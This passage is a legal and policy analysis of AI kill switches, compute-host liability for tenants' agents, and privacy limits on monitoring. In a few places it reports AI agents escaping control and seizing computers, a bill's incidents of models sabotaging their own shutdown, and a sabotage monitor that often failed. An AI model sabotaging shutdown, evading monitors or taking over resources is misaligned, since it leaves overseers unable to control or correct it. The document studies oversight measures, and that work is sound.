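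RAND also ran four exercises in 2025, in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the US president's security advisers. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack turned out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the players considered the government poorly equipped to shut down selected systems without shutting down everything, and noted that it would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information about the agents. The players wanted plans for working with companies, communications that the agents could not compromise, and a private channel to China.

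The players said that isolating possibly compromised data centres was one of the steps worth taking regardless of who was behind the attack. This could be worse for the hospital in the earlier example than losing its account, because every tenant in the building would go offline together. The players also asked for backup systems for health care, and without those a government would have good reason to hesitate before isolating a data centre. The exercises recorded what experienced people said they would want in a fictional crisis, but did not test whether isolating data centres would work.

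### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal for a government power to shut down AI came from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to suspend a single user, stop a model from running or shut it down altogether. The rules could also call for milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider whether a step might disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a hospital.

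After a covered incident, the Secretary could order the company to act. Covered incidents include a model sabotaging its own shutdown, pursuing unintended goals, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model and its telemetry and, where practicable, notify users. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost $20 million a day.

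The Act would cover only part of some compute providers' business. It would bind a company that operates a covered model, offers it to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. A cloud company that sells access to leading models could meet all three conditions. But when that company rents a server to a tenant who installs an open-weight model, the tenant operates the model, and few such tenants earn that much from one. The Secretary could revise the definitions by rule each year, based partly on how companies release their models' weights, but the text does not mention plain server rental. The Act would therefore add no obligations for a host that only rents out the server, even though that host may be the only company able to stop the agent.

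*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) argues that the government needs a proper power because it had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners, including those in the United States, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. An official said the department acted after another company claimed to have got past Mythos's safeguards (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The department relaxed the controls about two and a half weeks later, and Fable 5 came back worldwide (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government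 standoff*, 2026).

The Act might not have authorised that order, because a weakness in a model's safeguards is not on its list of covered incidents. The Act would improve on the June procedure by setting deadlines for review. It would also require the Secretary to explain an order to Congress, but it would not expressly require an explanation to the company or its customers.

Bill Gates thinks the debate about an AI kill switch is premature. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", and he would prefer mandatory monitoring. The July agents did grab computers, at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, but both companies were able to stop them once they noticed. The delay in July was therefore in detecting the agents, as Gates's argument implies, and a government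 power to order a shutdown would not have shortened it.

In September the Senate blocked a related bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. Giella also describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for tracking agents, verifying who runs them, and granting and revoking their access. Such standards could be more useful to a host than a shutdown power, because they might let the host stop one agent without suspending the tenant.

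### What companies built in 2026

MuleSoft, owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that works at this finer level. Axios reports that an operator can stop one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. In the hospital example, the software company could have used it to stop the reminder agent alone. A host that rents out plain servers usually cannot tell one agent's session from another.

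OpenAI wants shutdowns for severe problems to become fully automatic. It estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, an expense that a seller of cheap servers could hardly afford. Anthropic has focused on whether AI monitors can recognise sabotage at all. In a test of 40 simulated attacks, each repeated ten times, its monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten, according to Axios. An automatic shutdown that relied on that monitor would often have failed to happen when it was needed.

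Gruetzemacher recommends automatic switches, which act immediately and are easy to reset, mainly for accidents, and compares them with the halts that stop stock-market trading when prices fall too fast. If an AI deliberately resists control, people should authorise each more drastic step, from isolating particular systems, to denying the AI computing power, to shutting down electricity supplies in the most extreme cases. A host seldom knows at first whether it faces an accident or deliberate resistance, so a freeze that it can reverse in minutes is a reasonable first response to either.

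### Who should give the order

The argument for leaving the power with providers is that they control the machines and can act within minutes. A court needs evidence and a hearing, and the one that heard Parler's request took ten days to rule even though the facts were largely public. Governments also lack the technical information, as the players in RAND's exercises recognised. Experts were sceptical of government control even before the incidents of 2026. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 experts in early 2025, and they rated government restrictions on companies among the least promising measures and voluntary safety standards among the most promising.

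The argument for requiring an order from a court or regulator is that the provider would otherwise accuse the tenant, judge the case and enforce its own decision. The provider may compete with the tenant, or find it cheaper to drop a small customer than to investigate a complaint. The tenant may accept whatever the provider decides because moving to another cloud takes time. A judge has no such interest in the outcome and must give reasons that a higher court can review. An official's order offers less protection than a judge's. In June, for example, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models over concerns that the government had not explained in detail.

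The provider's advantage is greatest in the first hours, but the tenant's need for an independent decision grows the longer the suspension lasts. A law could therefore let a provider freeze one tenant's server on its own authority for a day or two. After that, if the tenant objects, the provider would have to lift the freeze or defend it before an independent reviewer. Unless lives are in immediate danger, a provider should need a judge's approval before cutting off a hospital or an entire data centre, and a judge should be on call at night. For the shop's agent, the procedure would usually end much earlier, when the owner answered the phone and switched the agent off.

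## Liability for what tenants do

A host has little reason to staff its abuse desk at night if it faces no consequences for ignoring complaints. Legislators could give it a reason by letting victims sue hosts that ignore them.

Suppose the bicycle shop's agent floods a competitor's website from noon on Sunday until noon on Thursday, and the competitor loses $10,000 in sales each day. At noon on Monday, the competitor's technician sends the host a complete complaint, but the host does nothing until Thursday. The shop's owner can't pay the $40,000. Whether the competitor can recover any of that money from the host depends largely on laws written with defamatory posts and pirated music in mind.

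### Section 230

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a tenant publishes a libellous article on a rented server, the victim can sue the tenant but generally not the host. The section also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, distinguish this kind of immunity from a safe harbour, which a company earns by taking specified precautions. A host with immunity may act on complaints but gains no legal advantage from it. Rustad and Koenig (2005), in *Rebooting Cybertort Law*, argue that courts stretched Section 230 from claims about publishing to nearly every civil wrong. They propose a limited duty to remove or block ongoing wrongdoing. The Supreme Court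 could have defined the section's scope in 2023 but avoided the question, according to Howe (2023), in *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content*.

A cloud host very probably counts as a protected service. The statute covers systems that give many users access to a server, and a federal appeals court applied it to the web host GoDaddy in 2015.

A flood of requests is less clearly "information". In *Green v. America Online* (2003), a user complained that other users had sent him a program that froze his computer. An appeals court held that the program was information and that AOL was immune. But in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), another appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, because their complaint was about the product's design, not about anything Snap had published. The bicycle shop's host would cite the AOL case. The competitor would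 reply that it objects to the host leaving a machine running, not to anything the host published.

A cloud company's position is weaker if it also serves the model. Section 230 protects the company only from liability for information that someone else provides, and a model's output may count partly as the company's own. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 hearing that AI-written text might fall outside the section.

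### Section 512

Section 512 of the US copyright act, added in 1998, gives hosts a safe harbour from damages for their customers' infringements. To qualify, a host must name a contact for copyright notices and promptly remove material when it receives a valid notice or otherwise learns of the infringement. It must also have a reasonable policy for terminating repeat infringers and apply it, and it must not profit directly from infringement that it could control. It does not have to monitor its customers. If a customer disputes a notice, the host restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues.

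These conditions give a host reason to answer complaints quickly and to assume they are valid, because it can lose the safe harbour if it keeps an unlawful file and loses almost nothing if it removes a lawful one.

Section 512 covers material stored "at the direction of a user", which includes most of what tenants keep on a cloud. If the shop's agent posted pirated repair manuals from its server, their publisher could send the host a notice. If the shop's owner had never asked for the manuals, the host's lawyers might have to argue about whose direction the agent was following. But a flood of requests doesn't infringe copyright, so Section 512 would not help either side in the competitor's case.

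### The European rules

The EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 applied one set of liability rules to almost all unlawful material, from libel to counterfeit goods. The Digital Services Act took over these rules and has applied in full since February 2024. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for information it stores for a customer as long as it has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or content. Once it knows, it must act promptly. In a claim for damages, it also loses protection if it knew of facts that made the illegality obvious.

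Making liability depend on actual knowledge gives a host a reason not to read complaints. Article 16 largely removes that incentive, because a precise notice gives the host actual knowledge if a careful host could see the illegality without detailed legal analysis. A server log showing 50,000 requests a minute might well meet that standard, but a complaint that the shop's agent copied prices in breach of a website's terms probably would not.

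The Act counts cloud providers as hosts, but Article 6 protects them only for information they store. The server stores the agent's program, but the harm comes from running it. If a court decided that the attack fell outside Article 6, the host would lose that protection but would not automatically be liable. The competitor would still have to show that the host had broken a duty under national law, such as a duty to take reasonable care.

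Article 8 bars governments and courts from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. The ban on requiring hosts to look for illegal activity covers an agent's behaviour more clearly than the liability shield does, since an attack is plainly an illegal activity even if it is not stored information. In *Scarlet v. SABAM* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice applied the Directive's earlier version of the ban and held that a Belgian court could not order an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music, indefinitely and at the provider's expense. A court may still order a host to deal with a specific case, for example by blocking one tenant's attacks on one hospital.

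### Two rulings on serving known wrongdoers

Two recent US Supreme Court rulings concern companies that knew some of their customers were breaking the law. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack in Turkey sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting ISIS recruit and raise money on their services. They sued under a statute against knowingly giving substantial help to terrorists. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. According to Mayer Brown (2023), the justices required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, on the Transnational Litigation Blog, quotes a passage in which the Court was wary of imposing liability for "mere passive nonfeasance", or failing to act. The justices also observed that the plaintiffs had identified no duty to cut off customers after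 discovering illicit use.

*Cox v. Sony* is closer to the competitor's case, because Cox, an internet provider, had received complaints about particular customers. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), music companies relied on more than 163,000 notices and argued that Cox kept repeat infringers for their subscription fees but disconnected customers who did not pay. Cox could not use Section 512, because a court had found that it lacked a reasonable policy on repeat infringers. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

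On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the finding of liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a provider is now liable for contributing to infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it. Continuing to serve a particular customer it knows will infringe is not enough. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) concludes that the majority seems to have rejected the older test, which made a company liable for knowingly making a material contribution to infringement.

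Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the majority's reasoning. She warned that internet providers "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability" and so have little reason to keep meeting the conditions of the Section 512 safe harbour. The majority replied that the safe harbour is only a defence and does not create liability.

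Neither ruling settles the competitor's case, because one concerns a terrorism statute and the other copyright law. But they suggest that a US court would not treat the bicycle shop's host as an accomplice merely because it ignored the technician's complaint. The competitor could still sue for negligence under state law, though US courts seldom require a company to control what its customers do. A host that advertised to criminals and promised to ignore complaints might be treated as an accomplice, because it would have tailored its service to wrongdoing.

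Congress can still create a duty. The *Cox* majority noted that when Congress wants to make one party liable for another's wrongs, it ordinarily says so in the statute. Sotomayor's warning also matters to the design of a safe harbour for compute, because companies meet a safe harbour's conditions to avoid liability, and after *Cox* US hosts face little of it.

### Making the cheapest preventer pay

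Legal economists ask who could have prevented a harm at the lowest cost, a party the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider". Making that party pay for the harm gives it a reason to prevent it.

Lichtman and Posner applied the idea to ISPs whose customers spread viruses. They begin with a delivery driver who injures a pedestrian. If victims can identify the driver and the driver can pay, making the employer liable too matters little, because the two can divide the risk in the employment contract. Employer liability matters a great deal if nobody can find the driver, the driver has no money, or the two cannot easily make such a contract.

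In those cases, Lichtman and Posner consider two reasons for making somebody else pay. One is control. An employer can test drivers and inspect vans, and liability encourages it to do so. The other, which they call activity level, applies even to accidents that the employer can't prevent. If the employer has to pay for them, it charges more for deliveries and customers order fewer.

Virus writers are hard to find and could never pay for the damage. ISPs are easy to find, as Hamdani also points out in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, and they control the point where a customer's computer meets the public network. Lichtman and Posner therefore wanted the law to hold ISPs responsible. They suggested that an ISP could compare each customer's traffic with its usual pattern, call customers whose traffic looked suspicious, and slow or cut connections that appeared to be hijacked. They put much less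 weight on activity level, because new internet users also benefit other people, and a rule that charged ISPs only for the harm would drive some of those users away.

The control argument applies well to a compute provider whose tenant is a criminal or has disappeared. It is weaker when an agent departs from a solvent operator's instructions, because the victim can sue the operator. Lichtman and Posner also assumed that an ISP could detect trouble much as a bank detects a stolen card. The tests of agent traffic described earlier support that assumption for a host checking one tenant after a complaint, but not for a host searching a million tenants. The control argument therefore supports holding hosts liable for ignoring complaints, but not for every misbehaving agent they fail to notice.

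Even Lichtman and Posner would not make a telephone company liable for crank calls. The company could reduce them by watching everyone's calling patterns, but they reject liability because that monitoring would reduce privacy and disrupt legitimate calls.

### A host with $5 million of harm

In 1947 Judge Learned Hand proposed a test for whether a defendant should have taken a precaution. The defendant was careless if

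B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would have prevented, and L is the loss. P × L is the expected harm that the precaution avoids.

Suppose that agents at one host cause outsiders $5 million of harm in an average year. Monitoring all tenants would cost $3 million a year and prevent $2 million of harm. Handling complaints properly would cost $0.3 million a year and prevent $1 million of harm. For the table, suppose also that the two precautions prevent different incidents.

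| What the host does | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Handles complaints | $0.3 million | $4 million | $4.3 million |
| Monitors all tenants | $3 million | $3 million | $6 million |
| Does both | $3.3 million | $2 million | $5.3 million |

Complaint handling passes Hand's test and monitoring fails it. A host that did both would prevent the most harm, but society would be $1 million worse off than with complaint handling alone. That loss would be larger if the two precautions caught some of the same agents. Monitoring would pass if its cost fell below $2 million or if agents became much more destructive.

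A host that passes the test may still not be the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Operators can limit an agent's spending and the addresses it may contact. If they could prevent $0.6 million of the $1 million in harm for $0.1 million, they should do so. The host's abuse desk would then prevent the other $0.4 million, which still exceeds its cost of $0.3 million. If operators could prevent $0.8 million, the desk would prevent only $0.2 million and would no longer be worth its cost.

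If the developer runs the model, it may be able to prevent harm more easily than the host, because it can read the prompts and stop every agent on an account. But it has no such control over an open-weight model on a rented server. Honest operators will take simple precautions themselves, so the remaining harm for the host to prevent will come largely from tenants whom nobody else can or will stop, such as criminals and absent owners.

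### Replies to Lichtman and Posner

The legal scholar Neal Katyal argued that an ISP earns so little from a risky customer that it would drop the customer to avoid liability. Lichtman and Posner reply that the ISP could raise its price, and that customers who value the service would pay. They concede that some useful customers would leave rather than pay more, since part of the benefit of having them online goes to others, but they would rather subsidise those customers than excuse ISPs from liability. They note that cities enforce health rules on restaurants even though restaurants bring customers to neighbouring shops.

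A host can cover its legal risk by raising the price only while the risk is small. If the bicycle shop pays $100 a year for its server and adds $15 to the host's expected legal costs, the host can charge $115. But after a rival accuses the shop of an attack, the host may put the expected cost at $5,000, which the shop is unlikely to pay. The host will then close the account, even if it doubts the accusation. Over-blocking is therefore most likely just after a complaint, when an innocent tenant most needs a fair hearing.

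The other objection was that customers would neglect their own security if somebody else had to pay. Lichtman and Posner answer that drivers are liable for hitting pedestrians, but courts reduce the damages when the pedestrian was careless. Under such a rule, a victim that had left its passwords in a public dataset would recover less from a host.

Harper (2005), in *How to regulate the Net?*, argues that it is morally wrong to hold people accountable for acts they did not plan, commit or take part in. This is a strong argument against holding a host liable for an attack it could not have known about. It is weaker when the host ignored a good complaint, because the host is then answering for its own failure. According to a summary by EFF, a digital rights group, Harper also predicted that ISPs would protect themselves by locking down the internet at the expense of their subscribers' privacy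 and freedom.

Dourado (2012), in *Internet Security without Law*, replies that ISPs already police one another. He cites a survey of 142,210 agreements to exchange traffic between networks, of which more than 99.5% were informal "handshake" deals that either side could end at will. A network that tolerates criminals therefore risks being disconnected, as happened to McColo. Dourado argues that courts are slower and less flexible. In 2007, for example, criminals began to build botnets without a central server, so shutting down such servers became less useful. Network engineers could adjust at once, but a court's definition of reasonable care might have lagged for years. ISPs that feared lawsuits would also have their lawyers check every warning before sharing it. And since many ISPs are tiny, victims would have trouble collecting damages from them, too.

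Dourado's warning about information sharing applies to hosts, which need to tell one another about misbehaving agents within hours. His confidence in informal sanctions seems less justified. Van Eeten and colleagues found wide gaps in infection rates among similar ISPs, which suggests that the sanctions left many free to do little. Dourado himself reports that hosts that ignore complaints could charge criminals up to ten times the usual price. The threat of disconnection is also not credible against clouds as large as Azure or AWS.

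### Who answers for an agent in 2026

The US debate has so far focused on developers and operators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

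Anna Collard, a security adviser, sees less of a gap. In TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, she argues that the organisation that deploys an agent remains accountable for the agent's actions because it chooses the agent's tools, access and safeguards. Companies like to blame an escaped agent on a "misconfiguration", but Collard thinks a court might treat that as evidence of carelessness. She and Weil are partly discussing different things, since a company can be negligent without the intent that a criminal conviction requires.

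Two proposals in Congress would make it easier to sue or prosecute. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to hold operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

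Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers, and Stanciuc adds that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, also wants strict liability for the developers of the most powerful systems, but only for catastrophic harm. It argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only the developer has access to the evidence, and that developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller companies that can't test or repair the model.

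Other proposals divide responsibility differently. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, treats AI systems much like other products. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, responsibility can pass to a company that deploys a system if the company substantially modifies or intentionally misuses it. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would let victims sue developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a general duty of care for AI companies, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

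As reported, none of these proposals singles out a company that only rents out the server. That makes sense for an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, where OpenAI was both developer and operator, had the best evidence and could afford to pay. But it leaves a gap when a criminal runs an open-weight model, because the victim may not find an operator to sue or a developer that could have intervened. *From Compute to Coercion* addresses hosts directly, though mainly in connection with hostile state operations. It would scale a provider's duties to the severity and likelihood of the harm, what the provider knew, how much control and influence it had over the customer, and what it could reasonably do. It concentrates on duties that apply before harm occurs and does not set out who should pay afterwards.

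### How a host would respond to each rule

Under strict liability, the host in the example would pay for all the harm its tenants' agents caused. It would still choose complaint handling and reject monitoring, because $4.3 million is the lowest total in the table. Under a negligence rule with a well-informed court, it would make the same choice but pay only the $0.3 million for complaint handling, since the court would not find it negligent for declining to monitor. Victims would bear the remaining $4 million unless they could recover it from operators or developers. The choice of rule therefore need not change the host's precautions, but it does change who pays for the remaining harm.

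Real courts are less predictable. A jury that has just seen a hospital's losses may decide that the host should have monitored after all, and a cautious host will overspend on monitoring or drop risky tenants to avoid that verdict. Negligence is also hard to prove, as the Future of Life Institute points out. The competitor can show when it complained, but the host holds the records of who read the complaint and what they did.

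Strict liability avoids that dispute. Because the host pays whether or not it knew about an attack, it has no reason to avoid finding out. But strict liability also leads to more over-blocking. A host that had to pay for every attack would want to drop any tenant that outsiders accused, and might refuse to rent to security researchers or other customers whose legitimate work looks alarming.

If liability depends on what a host knows, the host can avoid it by arranging not to know. Lichtman and Posner want courts to be sceptical of such arrangements, and cite taxi companies that make each cab a separate corporation to limit what victims can collect. They also quote a 2003 ruling against the file-sharing service Aimster, in which an appeals court said that a service could not gain immunity by using encryption to avoid learning of wrongdoing. It would be a mistake to hold confidential computing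 against a host that sold it to protect hospitals' data and still kept the account and traffic records it needed to check complaints, though the same reasoning might lead a court to do so.

A safe harbour tells the host in advance what it must do, but its conditions can require wasteful precautions. Suppose a law made the host strictly liable unless it handled complaints and monitored every tenant. Meeting these conditions would cost the host $3.3 million, while failing to meet them would cost it at least $4.3 million in precautions and damages. The host would therefore pay for monitoring, even though monitoring costs $1 million more than the harm it avoids. Companies' willingness to meet a safe harbour's conditions is thus not evidence that the conditions are sensible.

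### A safe harbour for compute

A workable safe harbour would borrow its structure from Section 512 and replace the parts that don't suit running software.

| Condition | How it would differ from the copyright rules |
|---|---|
| Receive complaints at a published contact, day and night | A server can do serious damage overnight, while a pirated song can usually wait |
| Save the matching records as soon as a complaint arrives | A removed file can be restored, but a short-lived sandbox may leave nothing else behind |
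| Decide on urgent, well-supported complaints within an hour, and on others by the next working day | Section 512 requires prompt action but sets no number of hours |
| Take the mildest step likely to stop the harm | Blocking one address may be enough, so the host need not remove the agent |
| Review a disputed suspension within a day | A shop could fail during the 10 to 14 business days that Section 512 allows |
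| Restrict or close accounts after repeated confirmed attacks | Only incidents that the host has checked would count, because a rival could send 20 false notices |

A host that met these conditions would not be liable to victims for harm caused by a tenant's agent, or to the tenant for a suspension made in good faith. The law would expressly not require general monitoring, and a host would not lose protection merely for choosing to look for attacks. The Digital Services Act has a similar rule for voluntary investigations. A host that deliberately courted criminals would lose the safe harbour, however quickly it responded to reports.

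A host that leaves the safe harbour should not be liable for everything. A statute could make it liable for the harm that timely action would have prevented, and require it to prove from its own records that it had met the conditions. In the competitor's case, the host should have blocked the flood by 1 p.m. on Monday but waited another 71 hours. At $10,000 a day, it would owe about $29,600. The competitor would have to recover the other $10,400 from the shop, because the host received no complaint during the first day and then had an hour to respond.

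This rule would also limit a problem that Dourado raises. If every company involved in an attack can be liable for the whole loss, victims will pursue the richest one, and rich companies will avoid dealing with small ones. A host that pays only for its own delay can rent to a small reseller without taking on all of the reseller's risks.

The conditions would need regular revision, because a one-hour deadline may be too long for future agents and a fixed list would encourage hosts to meet its terms and do nothing more. A regulator could update the deadlines each year from published complaint figures and test complaints, which would be quicker than waiting for court rulings. The safe harbour would still leave some victims with nothing, because a host that met every condition would owe no money if an anonymous tenant's agent did all its damage before anybody complained.

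## Privacy and limits on government-ordered monitoring

However quickly a host responds to complaints, it will miss misbehaving agents that nobody has complained about. A government could order hosts to look for them, but the search would cover every tenant, and nearly all tenants have done nothing wrong. The Constitution limits such orders in the United States, as do data-protection law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights in the EU.

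### What tenants have to lose

A company that trains a model on rented chips may keep its most valuable trade secrets on the provider's machines. The software company that runs a hospital's appointment system stores patients' names and the clinics they attend, and law firms store advice that a court could not normally make them reveal. If a civil servant sends documents to a newspaper's server, the host's log of that connection could expose the source even if no one reads the documents.

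Patients and sources whose information a tenant stores never chose the host and may not know it exists. They cannot move their data to another cloud if they dislike the monitoring, as the tenant can. Monitoring also creates new copies of sensitive material, which an outsider or a dishonest employee could steal.

Lu (2025) reports in *Compute Monitoring* that AWS promises not to access customers' content without their consent, and that Microsoft says it builds no backdoors into its products. But AWS makes an exception for disclosures the law requires, so a new law could weaken its promise without any change to the contract.

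Lu asks what the US Constitution would allow if the government made compute providers report on customers who train AI models. Most of her reasoning applies equally to customers who run agents.

### When a host searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government and usually requires a warrant. It does not restrict a company that searches for its own reasons. But if the company searches mainly to help the government, courts treat it as a government agent, and the search must meet the same standards as a police search.

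The Supreme Court has set no clear test for when a private company's search counts as a government search, so lower courts have devised their own. According to Lu, three federal appeals courts ask whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government. Two others ask, among other things, whether the government compelled the search.

Most of the recent cases concern scanning for child abuse images, and courts have usually treated the companies as private actors. In 2020, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Google was not a government agent when it compared customers' files with known images, because Section 2258A does not require companies to look for such images. In another case, Facebook only had to state that it had an independent business purpose.

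A law that ordered hosts to search tenants' files or memory for misbehaving agents would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. The large providers are not known to inspect the models their customers train, and they have designed their services to prevent their own access, so Lu doubts they could claim to be searching for their own reasons. She thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have avoided this problem because it required providers to report only what they already knew.

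### What the police may open

Even when a host has searched for its own reasons, the police may only repeat the host's search. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter stopped an email because one of its four attached images had the same digital fingerprint as a known abuse image. AOL forwarded the email unopened to NCMEC, the national clearinghouse for such reports, where an analyst opened it and viewed all four images. The Tenth Circuit, in an opinion by future Justice Neil Gorsuch, held that this was a government search and that it went beyond AOL's, because nobody at AOL had opened the email and it could have contained any kind of private material.

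The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), where the government viewed files that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had seen. Lu notes that two other appeals courts disagree. The Sixth Circuit, for example, thought Google's matching was so reliable that the government learned nothing new by viewing flagged files.

That reasoning would hardly help with AI agents, because a matching fingerprint almost certainly means a known image, whereas most automated alerts about agents would probably be false. Except in an emergency, police anywhere in the country would probably need a warrant to open a flagged tenant's files. The host's staff could read the files first, but that would invade the tenant's privacy just as much. Lu also warns that the staff would need reasons of their own to read them.

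The warrant requirement would do little to hinder investigators who have strong evidence. The Tenth Circuit was confident that police would have no trouble getting a warrant on facts like those in *Ackerman*. They would have more trouble if they relied on a weak automated alert, which is when tenants most need the protection.

*Ackerman* also matters to the design of a clearinghouse for reports about agents. The court called NCMEC a government entity partly because Congress had given it duties and powers that no other private body had, and because up to 75% of its budget came from the federal government. A clearinghouse set up the same way would need a warrant to open unread files. An industry-run exchange, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose, would be freer to examine what its members sent.

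### Encrypted files and business records

The Fourth Amendment protects a customer who has a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu argues that encryption strengthens that expectation, much as locking a briefcase does. The law professor Orin Kerr had argued otherwise in 2001, comparing encryption to writing in a foreign language, which the police have always been free to translate. Lu finds more persuasive the reply that an outsider can learn a language but cannot guess a modern encryption key. A customer who chooses confidential computing goes further and prevents even the cloud provider from seeing the data. But according to Lu, courts have not yet decided whether customers can reasonably expect privacy in what they store in the cloud.

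The main obstacle is the third-party doctrine, under which people lose protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979. Lu concludes that the doctrine also covers the amount of computing a tenant buys, usage logs and payment details, because a host needs these for its ordinary business. She thinks encrypted content remains protected.

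The Court has since narrowed the doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that obtaining seven days of a person's phone-location records was a search, even though the phone company had collected them for its own business. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), it extended this holding to two hours of location data stored by Google. The majority compared the data to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even on Google's servers.

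*Chatrie* supports Lu's view of content, but both cases weaken her view of usage records. If a business purpose were enough to remove protection, Carpenter would have lost. The number of chips a tenant rents reveals little about anyone's life, but a log of every address a server contacts reveals much more and could expose the newspaper's source. Pouryousef and colleagues could often infer the type of prompt from encrypted traffic alone. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) predicts that courts will be more willing to protect data that reveals a user's personal activities.

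A law requiring every tenant's detailed traffic logs would therefore be riskier than one requiring only totals. The government would still have a good defence, because *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concerned the movements of people carrying phones, not connections made by a company's server. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that the majority's reasoning might one day cover Amazon purchase histories, but he accepted that the ruling did not.

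### Whether customers have agreed to it

A customer who consents to a search cannot object to it later. Every tenant accepts the host's terms of service, but courts disagree about whether this counts as consent. According to Lu, one court held that a Microsoft customer had consented to scanning of his OneDrive folders by accepting terms that let Microsoft open them to enforce its rules. The Sixth Circuit held that an email provider's right of access did not remove its customer's expectation of privacy. A third court distinguished between a passing mention of the police and a clear warning that the provider would actively help them.

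The large cloud providers would struggle to rely on consent to search a rented server, because Lu found no terms at AWS, Azure or Google Cloud announcing that the companies monitor content for the police. They could add a clear warning, but many customers would not read it. The argument from consent looks weaker still after *Chatrie*, which NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) reads as meaning that people do not give up constitutional protection by accepting an app's terms. A court might hold a business to the cloud contract it signed, since a business that negotiates a contract has more choice than a phone user, but the hospital's patients did not sign anything.

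### Being forced to report or to write code

The First Amendment also protects providers from being forced to speak. The government can still require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the burden is not excessive. Lu places customers' names, payment details, and the time and size of a training run in this category. A court might more strictly examine a duty to report whether a customer's model could be used maliciously, because that is a judgement.

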